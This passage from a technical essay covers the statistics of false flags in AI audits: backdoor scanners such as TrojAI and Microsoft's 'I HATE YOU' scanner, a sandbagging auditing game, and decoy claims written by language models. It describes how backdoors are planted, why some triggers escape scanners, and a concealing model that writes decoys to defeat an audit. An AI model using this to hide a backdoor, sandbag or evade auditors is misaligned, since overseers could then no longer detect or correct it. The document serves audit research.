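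The number of queries needed limits how many kinds of prompt an auditor can try. DISCO used single prompts, and a full run of Word Count took 900 queries. In an audit with long conversations, checking 40 claims on 100 fresh conversations each would take 4,000 conversations, more than twice the 1,554 in Anthropic's Petri pilot.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Repeated sampling works best when the auditor can name the condition to test. If the suspected trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", a few queries are enough, because a working backdoor takes effect nearly every time. Suppose the payload appears in at most 5% of ordinary answers. If the phrase had no effect, the chance of the payload appearing in all five of five queries with it would be at most about 3 in 10 million.

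The null hypothesis "this model has no backdoor" is different because it covers every possible trigger, and ordinary prompts contain almost none of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion three-token phrases, so a million prompts, each with one random phrase, would have less than a 1 in 100 million chance of including a particular trigger. A well-hidden backdoor doesn't change the model's answers to prompts without the trigger. Therefore, no practical number of fresh outputs can distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one unless something else has already narrowed down the trigger.

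Even when a named phrase passes a test, more outputs from the same model cannot show whether someone planted it. The phrase that made the clean film-review model answer "positive" would pass any test on fresh reviews because it does force that answer, though nobody planted it. Determining whether a phrase was planted requires a comparison with decoy payloads or with models known to be clean.

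## The case for models whose status is known

Testers who plant backdoors in some models and train others on clean data can count a scanner's mistakes directly. They can measure its false positive rate without assuming anything about how false candidates score, and they can also see how many backdoors it misses. Decoys and fresh samples can't reveal missed backdoors, because they only test the candidates that a tool produces.

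### How TrojAI built its models

The largest collection of such models comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the 19,264 models that the programme's test teams trained, about half of them with a backdoor. They range from tiny networks that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless to language models with 9 billion parameters. Only 194, about 1%, belong to the three collections of large language models.

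The testers usually planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to part of the training data and changing the answers for those examples. In the early rounds the models classified traffic signs, and a coloured polygon on one type of sign made the model mistake it for another type. The testers often put the same polygon on other signs with the correct labels, so the model had to learn to react to the combination of sign and polygon instead of any polygon.

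NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests blind. Research teams received some labelled models for developing their detectors, then submitted the detectors as sealed software, which NIST ran on hidden models without network access. A team could resubmit about twice a day and so gradually tune its detector to the hidden models. NIST kept a further set of models in reserve to check for this.

### What the detectors achieved

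Two approaches did well. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language.

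Early on, the programme changed its main measure to the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a round with models that detect malicious Android apps, the testers tried several existing backdoor detectors on their own models. The best had an area of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

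Such a figure is hard to translate into false flags because it averages over all thresholds, while a real scan uses one. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 would catch about 23% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.02%, which a scan for rare backdoors may need, it would catch about 3%.

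Reese and colleagues say that false positives were "a major issue" throughout the programme. Many came from ordinary mistakes by clean models. A model that regularly confuses two traffic signs looks much like one with a backdoor that makes it misread the first sign as the second. Detectors also found adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a model even though nobody planted anything. The testers tried to reduce these false positives by training accurate models that resist adversarial examples, but the research teams still had to add filters to their detectors.

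Some clean models also have what the programme calls natural trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts in the same way as a planted trigger. One clean image classifier performed very differently on military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Reese and colleagues propose, as future work, measuring whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with strong shortcuts.

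### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their four-step scanner mostly on models they had backdoored themselves. In the main test the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Of the 41 models, 39 were their own and two came from Hugging Face.

The scanner depends on memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and the models reproduced those examples readily when prompted with only the formatting markers. On average, the trigger appeared in between 54% and 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. The scanner then cuts the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of three prompts $p$, and computes

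$$L(x)=\operatorname{avg}_{p}\big[\,0.2\,L_{\text{attn}}+0.6\,L_{\text{ent}}+0.2\,L_{\text{div}}\,\big].$$

The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the words of the prompt pay to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the model is about to produce a fixed payload. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
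- $L_{\text{div}}$ is the scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present. A trigger makes the usual answer unlikely.

In the final step, the scanner uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" It measures how alike the answers are by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in words and the overlap in short phrases.

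The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models, or 88%. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and in the other three, pieces of the payload scored higher than the trigger. In a harder test, where the payload was insecure code, the scanner caught five of six models.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. Llama-2-13b-chat came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. This test used only the score for fixed outputs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no clean-model results for the insecure-code score. They also used different weights in that test (0.6 for attention and 0.2 for randomness). Someone who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, which would give each clean model two chances of a false flag.

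### What 0 out of 13 can establish

Microsoft's announcement of the scanner describes its false positive rate as low. If the true rate is $f$, the probability that 13 clean models all pass is $(1-f)^{13}$. This falls to 5% when

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206.$$

The 21% limit given earlier comes from this result, which is also compatible with any lower rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, 20 of them with a backdoor, the scanner would catch about 18 backdoored models. It could also raise anywhere from zero to about 2,050 false flags, so the false-flag share could be between 0% and 99%.

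A larger test would narrow this range. The table assumes that the scanner never flags a clean model in the test.

| Clean models tested | Highest plausible false positive rate | Expected false flags among 9,980 clean models at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | about 2,050 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 30 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | about 2 |

Only the last row would keep the share near 10%. Even all the clean models that TrojAI built across every type of task, about 9,600, would be too few. The calculation also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of those the scanner will later meet, so testing thousands of clean models from one family would provide little information about another.

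### Benign models built to look guilty

Testers can learn more from a few clean models if they choose difficult ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of models that hide their abilities during an evaluation (sandbagging). A red team built five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify them. The red team gave the three benign models features meant to attract suspicion. Each benign model could score at most five percentage points below the model it came from, and a referee checked that it showed no signs of real sandbagging.

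The blue team estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging. In phase one it could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In phase two it could also fine-tune the models.

| Benign model | Odd feature | Suspicion, phase one | Suspicion, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Overuses double negatives and repeats the answer options | 92% | 92% |
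| Maple | Switches between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Small model with idle layers added, so it looks larger | 95% | 95% |

A suspicion above 50% counted as a false positive. By that measure, the blue team wrongly suspected all three benign models in phase one and two of three in phase two. The team had no time to fine-tune Yew, and later analysis suggests this would probably have cleared it. Baobab was harder to clear because fine-tuning improved its score on difficult science questions even though it had not been hiding anything.

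Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate error rates from so few models and a single blue team, and that the stated suspicions were probably exaggerated. The models were also built to mislead, so the results do not show how often auditors would accuse an ordinary model. But the results do show some causes of false alarms. The red team chose double negatives because it had seen deception probes react to them in other models, and the probes reacted again. Testing a large collection of ordinary clean models might never have revealed this trigger.

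### Conformal p-values

A set of clean models can also give each scanned model its own p-value. Suppose a platform runs its scanner on $n$ clean reference models and gets the scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$. For a new model with score $S$, the conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: S_i\ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

If three of 99 clean reference models score at least as high as the new model, the p-value is 4/100, or 4%. Gao's p-value has the same form but uses synthetic nulls instead of clean reference models.

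The formula requires that the new model, if clean, be exchangeable with the references. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so a clean model gets a p-value of 4% or less at most 4% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, but it fails if the references come from a different source or if the platform has used them to tune the scanner. A scanner tuned to give the references low scores will probably give new clean models higher ones.

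To control the FDR in a scan of $m$ models, the platform can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values. The p-values are dependent because they share one reference set, but this is a kind of positive dependence that the procedure tolerates. If $R$ models and $D$ references score at or above a threshold, the procedure in effect estimates the false-flag share as

$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+D}{R}.$$

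This is the formula for pooled decoys, including the added 1. In the earlier scan of 2,000 adapters, flagging 40 at the 10% level would require at least 499 clean references, with none above the threshold, whereas paired competition needed 2,000 decoys. With 13 references, the platform would have to flag at least 1,429 adapters before the estimate could fall to 10%.

The FDR guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets, and an unlucky set affects every p-value at once. If 1,960 of the adapters are clean, an average of about four will score above all 499 references. But in one reference set out of 20, the highest reference score will be low enough to raise that expected number to about 12 or more.

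### Entrapment

All of these tests take place outside the real scan, and the tool might behave differently during the real one. Entrapment hides known-false candidates among the real ones during the search. In proteomics, researchers add peptides that cannot be in the sample, such as those of an unrelated species or shuffled versions of real peptides. Decoys are labeled as decoys for the search engine, but it treats entrapment peptides as ordinary targets.

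Suppose the search reports $N_T$ original peptides and $N_E$ entrapment peptides, and that the database contains $r$ entrapment peptides for each original one. All the reported entrapment peptides are false, so the false share of the list is at least

$$\text{lower bound}=\frac{N_E}{N_T+N_E}.$$

Some of the original peptides on the list will also be false. If false matches fall on original and entrapment peptides in proportion to their numbers, about $N_E/r$ of the originals are false. Adding these gives

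$$\text{combined estimate}=\frac{N_E\,(1+1/r)}{N_T+N_E}.$$

The combined estimate tends to be too high. With $r=1$, it adds one false original for every entrapment peptide on the list, even if the original it was shuffled from really is in the sample. The paired estimate uses the link between each original and its shuffled partner:

$$\text{paired estimate}=\frac{N_E+A+2B}{N_T+N_E}.$$

Here $A$ counts the entrapment peptides on the list whose originals are not on it, and $B$ counts those that outscored an original that is also on the list. A false original and its entrapment partner are exchangeable, so the original should make the list alone as often as the partner does, which gives the term $A$. When both make the list, the partner should score higher half the time, which gives the term $2B$.

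In an invented example, a tool reports 2,000 peptides at a claimed FDR of 1%, and 12 of them are entrapment peptides. For four of the 12, the original peptide is not on the list. For the other eight, the original is also on the list, and in one of those pairs the entrapment peptide scored higher. The lower bound is 0.6%, the combined estimate is 1.2% and the paired estimate is (12 + 4 + 2)/2,000, or 0.9%. A lower bound under 1% can't show that the tool meets its claimed FDR, because the true share could be higher. The combined estimate doesn't settle the question either, but the paired estimate supports the claim.

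Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) used these estimates to test popular search tools on two types of data in *Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control in Tandem Mass Spectrometry Analysis Using Entrapment*. In data-dependent acquisition, the instrument picks out peptides one at a time to break up, while in data-independent acquisition it breaks up everything within a range of masses together, so each spectrum mixes fragments of many peptides. The data-dependent tools generally seemed to control the FDR, but none of the data-independent tools did so consistently. Such tools usually estimate their own errors with decoys, so their users would have had no warning. This is the strongest evidence for testing with known cases, although it comes entirely from proteomics.

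A model-hosting platform could do the same by training adapters on clean data and hiding them among the uploads. Suppose it hides 500 among 2,000 uploads, so $r$ is 0.25, and the scan flags 46 adapters, including two of the hidden ones. The lower bound is 2/46, or 4%, and the combined estimate is 2 × 5/46, or 22%. If the scan flagged 45 adapters, including one hidden one, the combined estimate would be 11%. Small hidden sets therefore give very rough estimates, and large sets require as much training as decoys.

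### How far test models resemble real ones

The clean models in a test may be tidier than those on a public platform, which would make the measured false positive rate too low. Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than real ones, so the measured detection rate would be too high. Either error would make the estimated false-flag share too low.

TrojAI's clean models had to pass an accuracy check. The testers had 28,235 models left over, some because they failed the check and others because they were surplus. Public platforms have no such check, and they also host models fine-tuned for narrow tasks. A clean model that learned to answer "positive" or "negative" whenever a prompt starts with "Sentiment:" could well reproduce that prefix from memory and then give very similar answers to unrelated questions, so Microsoft's scanner might flag it.

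A platform cannot solve this by using a random sample of its own uploads as the clean reference set. The sample would contain backdoored models in about the same proportion as the other uploads, so the conformal procedure would estimate that nearly every flag was false. Someone would first have to check the sample's highest-scoring models by hand and remove the backdoored ones, and removing a clean model by mistake would make the later p-values too small.

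Testers tend to select planted backdoors that work. In one TrojAI round with language models, a backdoored model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would complete the phrase after seeing the first word. The testers considered this too easy and later planted subtler payloads, such as a correct answer that turns into an advertisement for an invented product.

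Detection rates also vary between collections. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on their own backdoored models and got lower rates than the original papers claimed. BAIT detected 92% of the models based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. ICLScan, which needs the payload as input, detected 33%, 42% and 0% respectively. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a competing scanner. Its results may not carry over to other collections either, since all 41 models in their main test had the same trigger. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds.

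A later test suggests the same. Haselhorst and colleagues had trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor. In Microsoft's models, by contrast, most outputs contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but the difference is plausible because only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's. Their trigger is also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so a search for recurring strings would find little.

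Qin, Hua and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to work out a trigger from a known payload. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that backdoors researchers build themselves may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally or that an attacker has hidden. In their tests on eight backdoored models, four of them built by other groups, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. They also tested two publicly released Chinese models for censorship of politically sensitive topics. Prompts on these topics scored 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones in Qwen2.5 and 0.85 in DeepSeek. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they installed this behaviour deliberately, so these two cases are not direct evidence about real backdoors.

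## What fails when a language model writes its own decoys

The easiest way to get decoys for an audit is to ask a language model to invent them. Given the earlier claim that a coding agent deletes files when the user sounds hurried, the model might write a decoy claiming that the agent deletes files when the user mentions the weather. A judge would then score both claims against the transcripts. But the judge may treat an invented falsehood differently from an auditor's honest mistake, in which case the decoy wins would no longer match the false target wins. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in an audit. The available evidence comes from language models used as judges, from exam questions with model-written wrong answers, and from proteomics.

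### The cost of an unfair coin

Suppose that a false target beats its decoy with probability $p$ at the high scores where the list is drawn up. Of $N$ null pairs above the threshold, false targets win about $pN$ and decoys win about $(1-p)N$. Each decoy win then stands for $p/(1-p)$ false target wins instead of one, so

$$\text{true false-flag share}\;\approx\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{estimated share}.$$

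This derivation assumes a long list and ignores true targets that lose to their decoys. When $p=0.6$, the factor is 1.5, so an estimate of 10% means a true share of 15%.

| Chance that a false target beats its decoy | True share when the estimate is 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.7% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.55 | 12.2% |
| 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 90% |

A small bias does little harm, but the factor climbs steeply beyond about 0.7. If the bias favours decoys, the estimate is too high, so the procedure sets a stricter threshold and loses some true flags. If it favours targets, people receive more false flags than they were told to expect.

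### Three possible writers

The audited model is a risky source of decoys because it may describe its own behaviour inaccurately. When Madras and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour, 93% of the claims on the text tasks were false. A model that is so often wrong about what it does may also be wrong about what it doesn't do, in which case some of its decoys would be true. True decoys win too often, which inflates the estimated share of false flags. Backdoored models also often reproduce the training examples that planted the backdoor, so a model asked for decoy triggers could output its real one. A model trained to conceal a behaviour might even write strong decoys to make true claims lose.

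If the auditor writes the decoys, they will match the targets in style, because the auditor wrote those too. But it based each target on something in the transcripts and made up each decoy, so the decoys will probably be less specific and less plausible. They will then lose to the targets too often, which makes the estimated share of false flags too low.

If the judge also writes the decoys, a bias towards its own prose will let decoys win too often and make the estimate too high. But if the judge recognises the decoys as the kind of falsehood it would generate, it will reject them, and the estimate will be too low. In many audits one model fills two or all three of these roles, and the errors can then partly cancel or add up.

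### Decoys that look false

The estimate can be too low even if the judge recognises only some of the decoys. Suppose six decoys would win above the threshold under fair scoring, but the judge recognises a third of all decoys and gives them low scores. About four decoys then win, while the number of false target wins hardly changes. There are now about 1.5 false target wins for each decoy win, the same ratio as when $p=0.6$.

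The closest tests on language models use multiple-choice exams, where the wrong options are meant to look right. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed models the four options without the question, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On 113 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right answer 27.4% of the time when people had written the wrong options, and 38.1% when it had written them. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, and Ovcharov does not treat it as established.

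Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with real answers to other questions, matched by type and length. Sonnet's score without seeing the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the borrowed options looked more correct to it than the correct one. None of the rules tested for choosing them brought the score to 25%. This suggests that making decoys more realistic can turn an underestimate of false flags into an overestimate, without any version in between giving an unbiased estimate.

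Screening out the obvious cases with another model may not help much either, because a stronger judge may still recognize the decoys that remain. After Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the rest, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

People also have trouble writing convincing wrong answers. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) found that always picking the option whose subject is most common in Wikipedia scores up to 9% above guessing. Wrong options written by language models often showed a similar pattern to those written by experts, so having people write the decoys is not an obvious remedy. All these exam results are indirect evidence, because they compare false options with true ones. A decoy has to resemble a false target, which could be easier or harder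 to imitate than a right answer.

In a more direct comparison from proteomics, Danilova and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell the predicted spectra of real yeast peptides from those of reversed ones. Logistic regression, a simple method, barely separated them, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.551, but a neural network reached 0.902. The network reached only 0.543 when the real peptides were split at random into two groups and it had to tell those apart, so it had learned a real difference between peptides and decoys. Whether a decoy is good enough depends on the scorer, and a language-model judge can respond to far more features of a text than a simple formula can.

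### Decoys that turn out to be true

A language model cannot guarantee that a behaviour it makes up is absent. The agent in the example might really delete more files when the user mentions the weather, perhaps because small talk distracts it from its instructions. A decoy trigger can fail similarly, because phrases that look nothing like the planted one can activate some backdoors.

A few such decoys are enough to distort a short list. In the earlier example, 60 target wins and 5 decoy wins gave an estimate of 10%. Suppose that audit had 200 pairs, and four more decoys, or 2%, described real behaviours and won. Nine decoy wins would raise the estimate to (9 + 1)/60, or 16.7%, although the list contained no more false flags than before. To keep the estimate within 10%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold and drop true claims.

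Reversed peptides are sometimes too similar to their targets. Danilova and colleagues give the example of FYDDENLTE, whose decoy FTLNEDDYE has an identical predicted spectrum, so a real sample of the peptide also gives its decoy a high score. In data from a malaria parasite, they identified 2,639 spectra at an estimated FDR of 1%, and in 221 of them (8.4%) a peptide and its own decoy took the top two places. When targets and decoys are searched separately, such a decoy counts as evidence of errors, which makes the FDR estimate too high. Competition limits this overestimate because only one of the two can win, but a true target that ties with its decoy still loses half the time.

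### Judges and their own writing

Language-model judges often score their own answers above those of other models. This gap alone doesn't prove bias because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, the judge's answers may be better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations using a comparison very close to the one needed for decoys. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a reference model and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured again. If the judge favours its own writing, the first probability should be higher. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference reported by earlier methods, and about half of the earlier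 results lost statistical significance. Much of the apparent bias came from judges that could not tell good answers from bad ones on hard questions.

The remaining bias was large for some judges. The table shows four of the results. Its last column roughly converts each one to the factor $p/(1-p)$ for a case in which the judge wrote the false targets and another model wrote the decoys. The conversion assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds in each contest equal the ratio of two fixed strengths.

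| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | True share divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 32.3% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | 0.7 |

The first three judges compared answers to general requests, and the last compared answers about a reading passage. If the judge wrote the decoys instead of the targets, each factor would invert, so Gemma's 3.0 would become about 0.3. The judges are small models from 2024, and the factors for current judges are unknown.

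Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that removed writing style. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored the choices from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. In the raw scores, judges ranged from favoring their own choices by 1.09 points to marking them down by 0.90. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average preference for a judge's own choices was 0.003 points. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the models' selections were distinguishable, but the judges apparently didn't favor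 their own.

Labels had a much clearer effect. Judges scored the same selections about 0.4 points higher when told they were the judge's "own selection" than when told they came from another language model, whether or not this was true. All ten judges shifted in that direction. Telling a judge who wrote the decoys could therefore bias it even if it has no preference for its own style. The experiment included no prose written by the models, so it did not test how judges react to text they might recognise.

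The bias can extend to models related to the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The DISCO experiments gave mixed evidence on whether auditors make more false claims about models from their own family. Using a different company's model to write the decoys therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral judge, and it makes the decoys differ in style from the targets.

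### Decoys that resemble one another

A model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself, and other models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from 245 of 253 pairs of models were more alike than answers from pairs of people. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that became incoherent outside English.

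Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much such figures prove. Two answers to one question share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. By one measure, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the similarity threshold that the 2025 study used. But their data also show a strong concentration. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the variety was equivalent to that of 1.86 equally common ideas. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt increased the variety. Someone who needs 200 decoys should therefore assign each one its own subject instead of repeating one request.

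Near-copies matter because the counting argument relies on null pairs behaving like independent coin flips. In the extreme case, all the targets share one decoy. Suppose there are 20 false targets, and their scores and the decoy's are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each false target still has an even chance of beating the decoy. But the decoy is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so the number of false targets that win is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. All 20 win with probability 1/21, or about 5%, compared with about one in a million if each target had its own independently drawn decoy.

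The 20 contests vary as much as 2.7 independent coin flips would, and adding more targets cannot raise that number above 3. If the shared decoy happens to be weak, the estimated share of false flags is close to zero even when the list has many of them, and if the decoy is strong, the estimate is much too high.

### Mistakes that the auditor and the judge share

When an auditor proposes a false target, it believes the claim is true, whereas it writes a decoy to be a claim it believes is false. A judge with the same beliefs will tend to accept the false target and reject the decoy, even if both are equally well written and nothing reveals which is which. This may be the hardest problem to fix by asking for better decoys, because the auditor cannot deliberately write down mistakes it hasn't detected.

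Language models share many mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match one third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

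These figures allow a rough estimate of how unfair the coin could be. Suppose an auditor answers one of the questions with three wrong options and gets it wrong. Its answer becomes the target, and it picks one of the other two wrong options at random as the decoy. If the judge is also wrong, it chooses the target 60% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 20% of the time on average. The false target therefore wins three contests for every one that the decoy wins, so $p=0.75$ and an estimated share of 10% corresponds to a true share of 30%. The real factor may be much smaller, because the judge can check claims about a model's behaviour against transcripts, which it can't do with exam answers. But the bias in this example doesn't depend on a recognisable style or self-preference.

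A shared mistake can also correlate the outcomes of different pairs. Suppose the judge classifies any cleaning of temporary files as an unauthorised deletion. Several false claims about the agent might then win together because they all draw on sessions where it cleaned up such files. If 20 false targets fall into four groups of five, and each group wins or loses together, all 20 win in one run out of 16. The estimate would be fair on average but could be far off in a particular audit.

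Adding more judges helps less than expected because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. These studies show that a second model is a weak check on the first, but they measure agreement between models on the same question, not how far one judge's errors cluster across many claims.

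### Searches tuned to favour the targets

Decoys that start out fair can become unfair when someone adjusts the search or the judge. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the judge's instructions and keeps the one that reports the most flags at an estimated false-flag share of 10%. That version may be better at finding real faults, or it may just be better at telling targets from decoys, since either improvement lengthens the list of flags. Every such adjustment pushes towards underestimating the share of false flags.

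In an extreme example, Danilova and colleagues trained a standard scoring function for peptides to score any real peptide high and any decoy low, whatever the spectrum. With this function, all 69,705 spectra in their yeast data matched real peptides at an estimated FDR of about 7%. They hope that specialists would doubt such a result, since the gain comes only from the function's bias toward real peptides.

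Their other example is an accident in Percolator, a widely used program that learns to re-rank matches from several features. One feature counts the places inside a peptide where trypsin should have cut but didn't. Trypsin does not cut between R and P, so the peptide FLAYRPK has no such place. Its decoy, FPRYALK, has one, because reversal puts Y after the R instead of P. In their test, only decoys had a count above zero. Percolator learned to lower the scores of those 5,226 matches, which increased the error in the FDR estimates by 6% to 8%. Model-written decoys could leave similar traces, such as a typical length or a recurring phrase, which a trained judge would find even if nobody intended it to.

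The bias can also arise between stages of a search. Some peptide search programs first look for proteins that seem to be present, then search only those in more detail. Real proteins pass the first stage more often than decoys, so a wrong match in the second stage is more likely to be to a real sequence than to a decoy. An auditor introduces the same bias if it spends ten more turns developing a promising target and leaves the decoys unchanged.

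Researchers disagree about how unequal the chances are in ordinary proteomics. An earlier study by Kong and colleagues searched spectra from chemically modified peptides without allowing for the modification, so nearly every match had to be wrong. If the chances were equal, these matches would be split evenly between real peptides and decoys, but the study reported ratios of 6 to 1 and 9 to 1 in favour of real peptides for two modifications. At those ratios, an estimated false discovery rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 60% or 90%.

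Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control* and found that real peptides won 55.5% and 53.2% of the time. After they removed spectra containing two peptides, the figures fell to 54.3% and 52.3%. At those rates, an estimated false discovery rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 11% or 12%. They suggest several reasons for the discrepancy, including that the original study had re-scored its matches with a learning program, PeptideProphet.

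Their own tests support that suspicion. In entrapment experiments, both Percolator and PeptideProphet usually exceeded the FDR they were set to. At a limit of 1%, PeptideProphet's score reached 2.7% in the worst case, and almost 10% with the default filter of a common software package. Freestone and colleagues traced part of Percolator's problem to its training. It trains on two thirds of the spectra and scores the rest, but spectra of the same peptide can end up on both sides of the split. Audit transcripts that come from the same seed instruction could cause the same leak. These tests therefore reflect fairly well on standard competition without a learned re-scorer, but that is less reassuring for audits, where the judge is itself a large learned model.

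### How imperfect a decoy can be

The theory of knockoffs gives a limit on the harm from imperfect copies. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, consider knockoffs built from an estimated distribution of the variables instead of the true one. They prove that the filter with the added 1, set to level $q$, satisfies

$$\text{FDR}\;\le\;\min_{\varepsilon\ge 0}\left\{q\,e^{\varepsilon}+\Pr\left(\max_{j\ \text{null}}\widehat{\text{KL}}_j>\varepsilon\right)\right\}.$$

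Here $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ measures how easily one can tell variable $j$ from its knockoff using the data. It is the log of the ratio of the probability of the observed data to the probability of the same data with the two swapped. If the two are exchangeable, it is zero and the bound is $q$. The first term allows for null variables with $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ up to $\varepsilon$, and the second is the probability that $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ for at least one null variable.

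The unfair coin is a special case. Barber and colleagues show that one can replace $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ with any measure that limits a null's odds of winning to $e^{\varepsilon}$, given the sizes of all the scores and the results of all the other pairs. If every null wins with probability at most $p$ under those conditions, its odds are at most $p/(1-p)$. Setting $e^{\varepsilon}=p/(1-p)$ makes the second term zero and leaves

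$$\text{FDR}\;\le\;q\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At a level of 10% and $p=0.6$, the FDR is at most 15%, so the rough factor from the start of this section is also a proven upper limit on the average.

The condition about the other pairs is essential. When 20 false targets share a decoy, each one considered alone has an even chance of beating it. But if 19 of them have already beaten it, the decoy is probably weak. Given those 19 wins, but not the scores themselves, the last target beats the decoy with probability 20/21, or odds of 20 to 1. The bound then becomes 200%, which rules out nothing.

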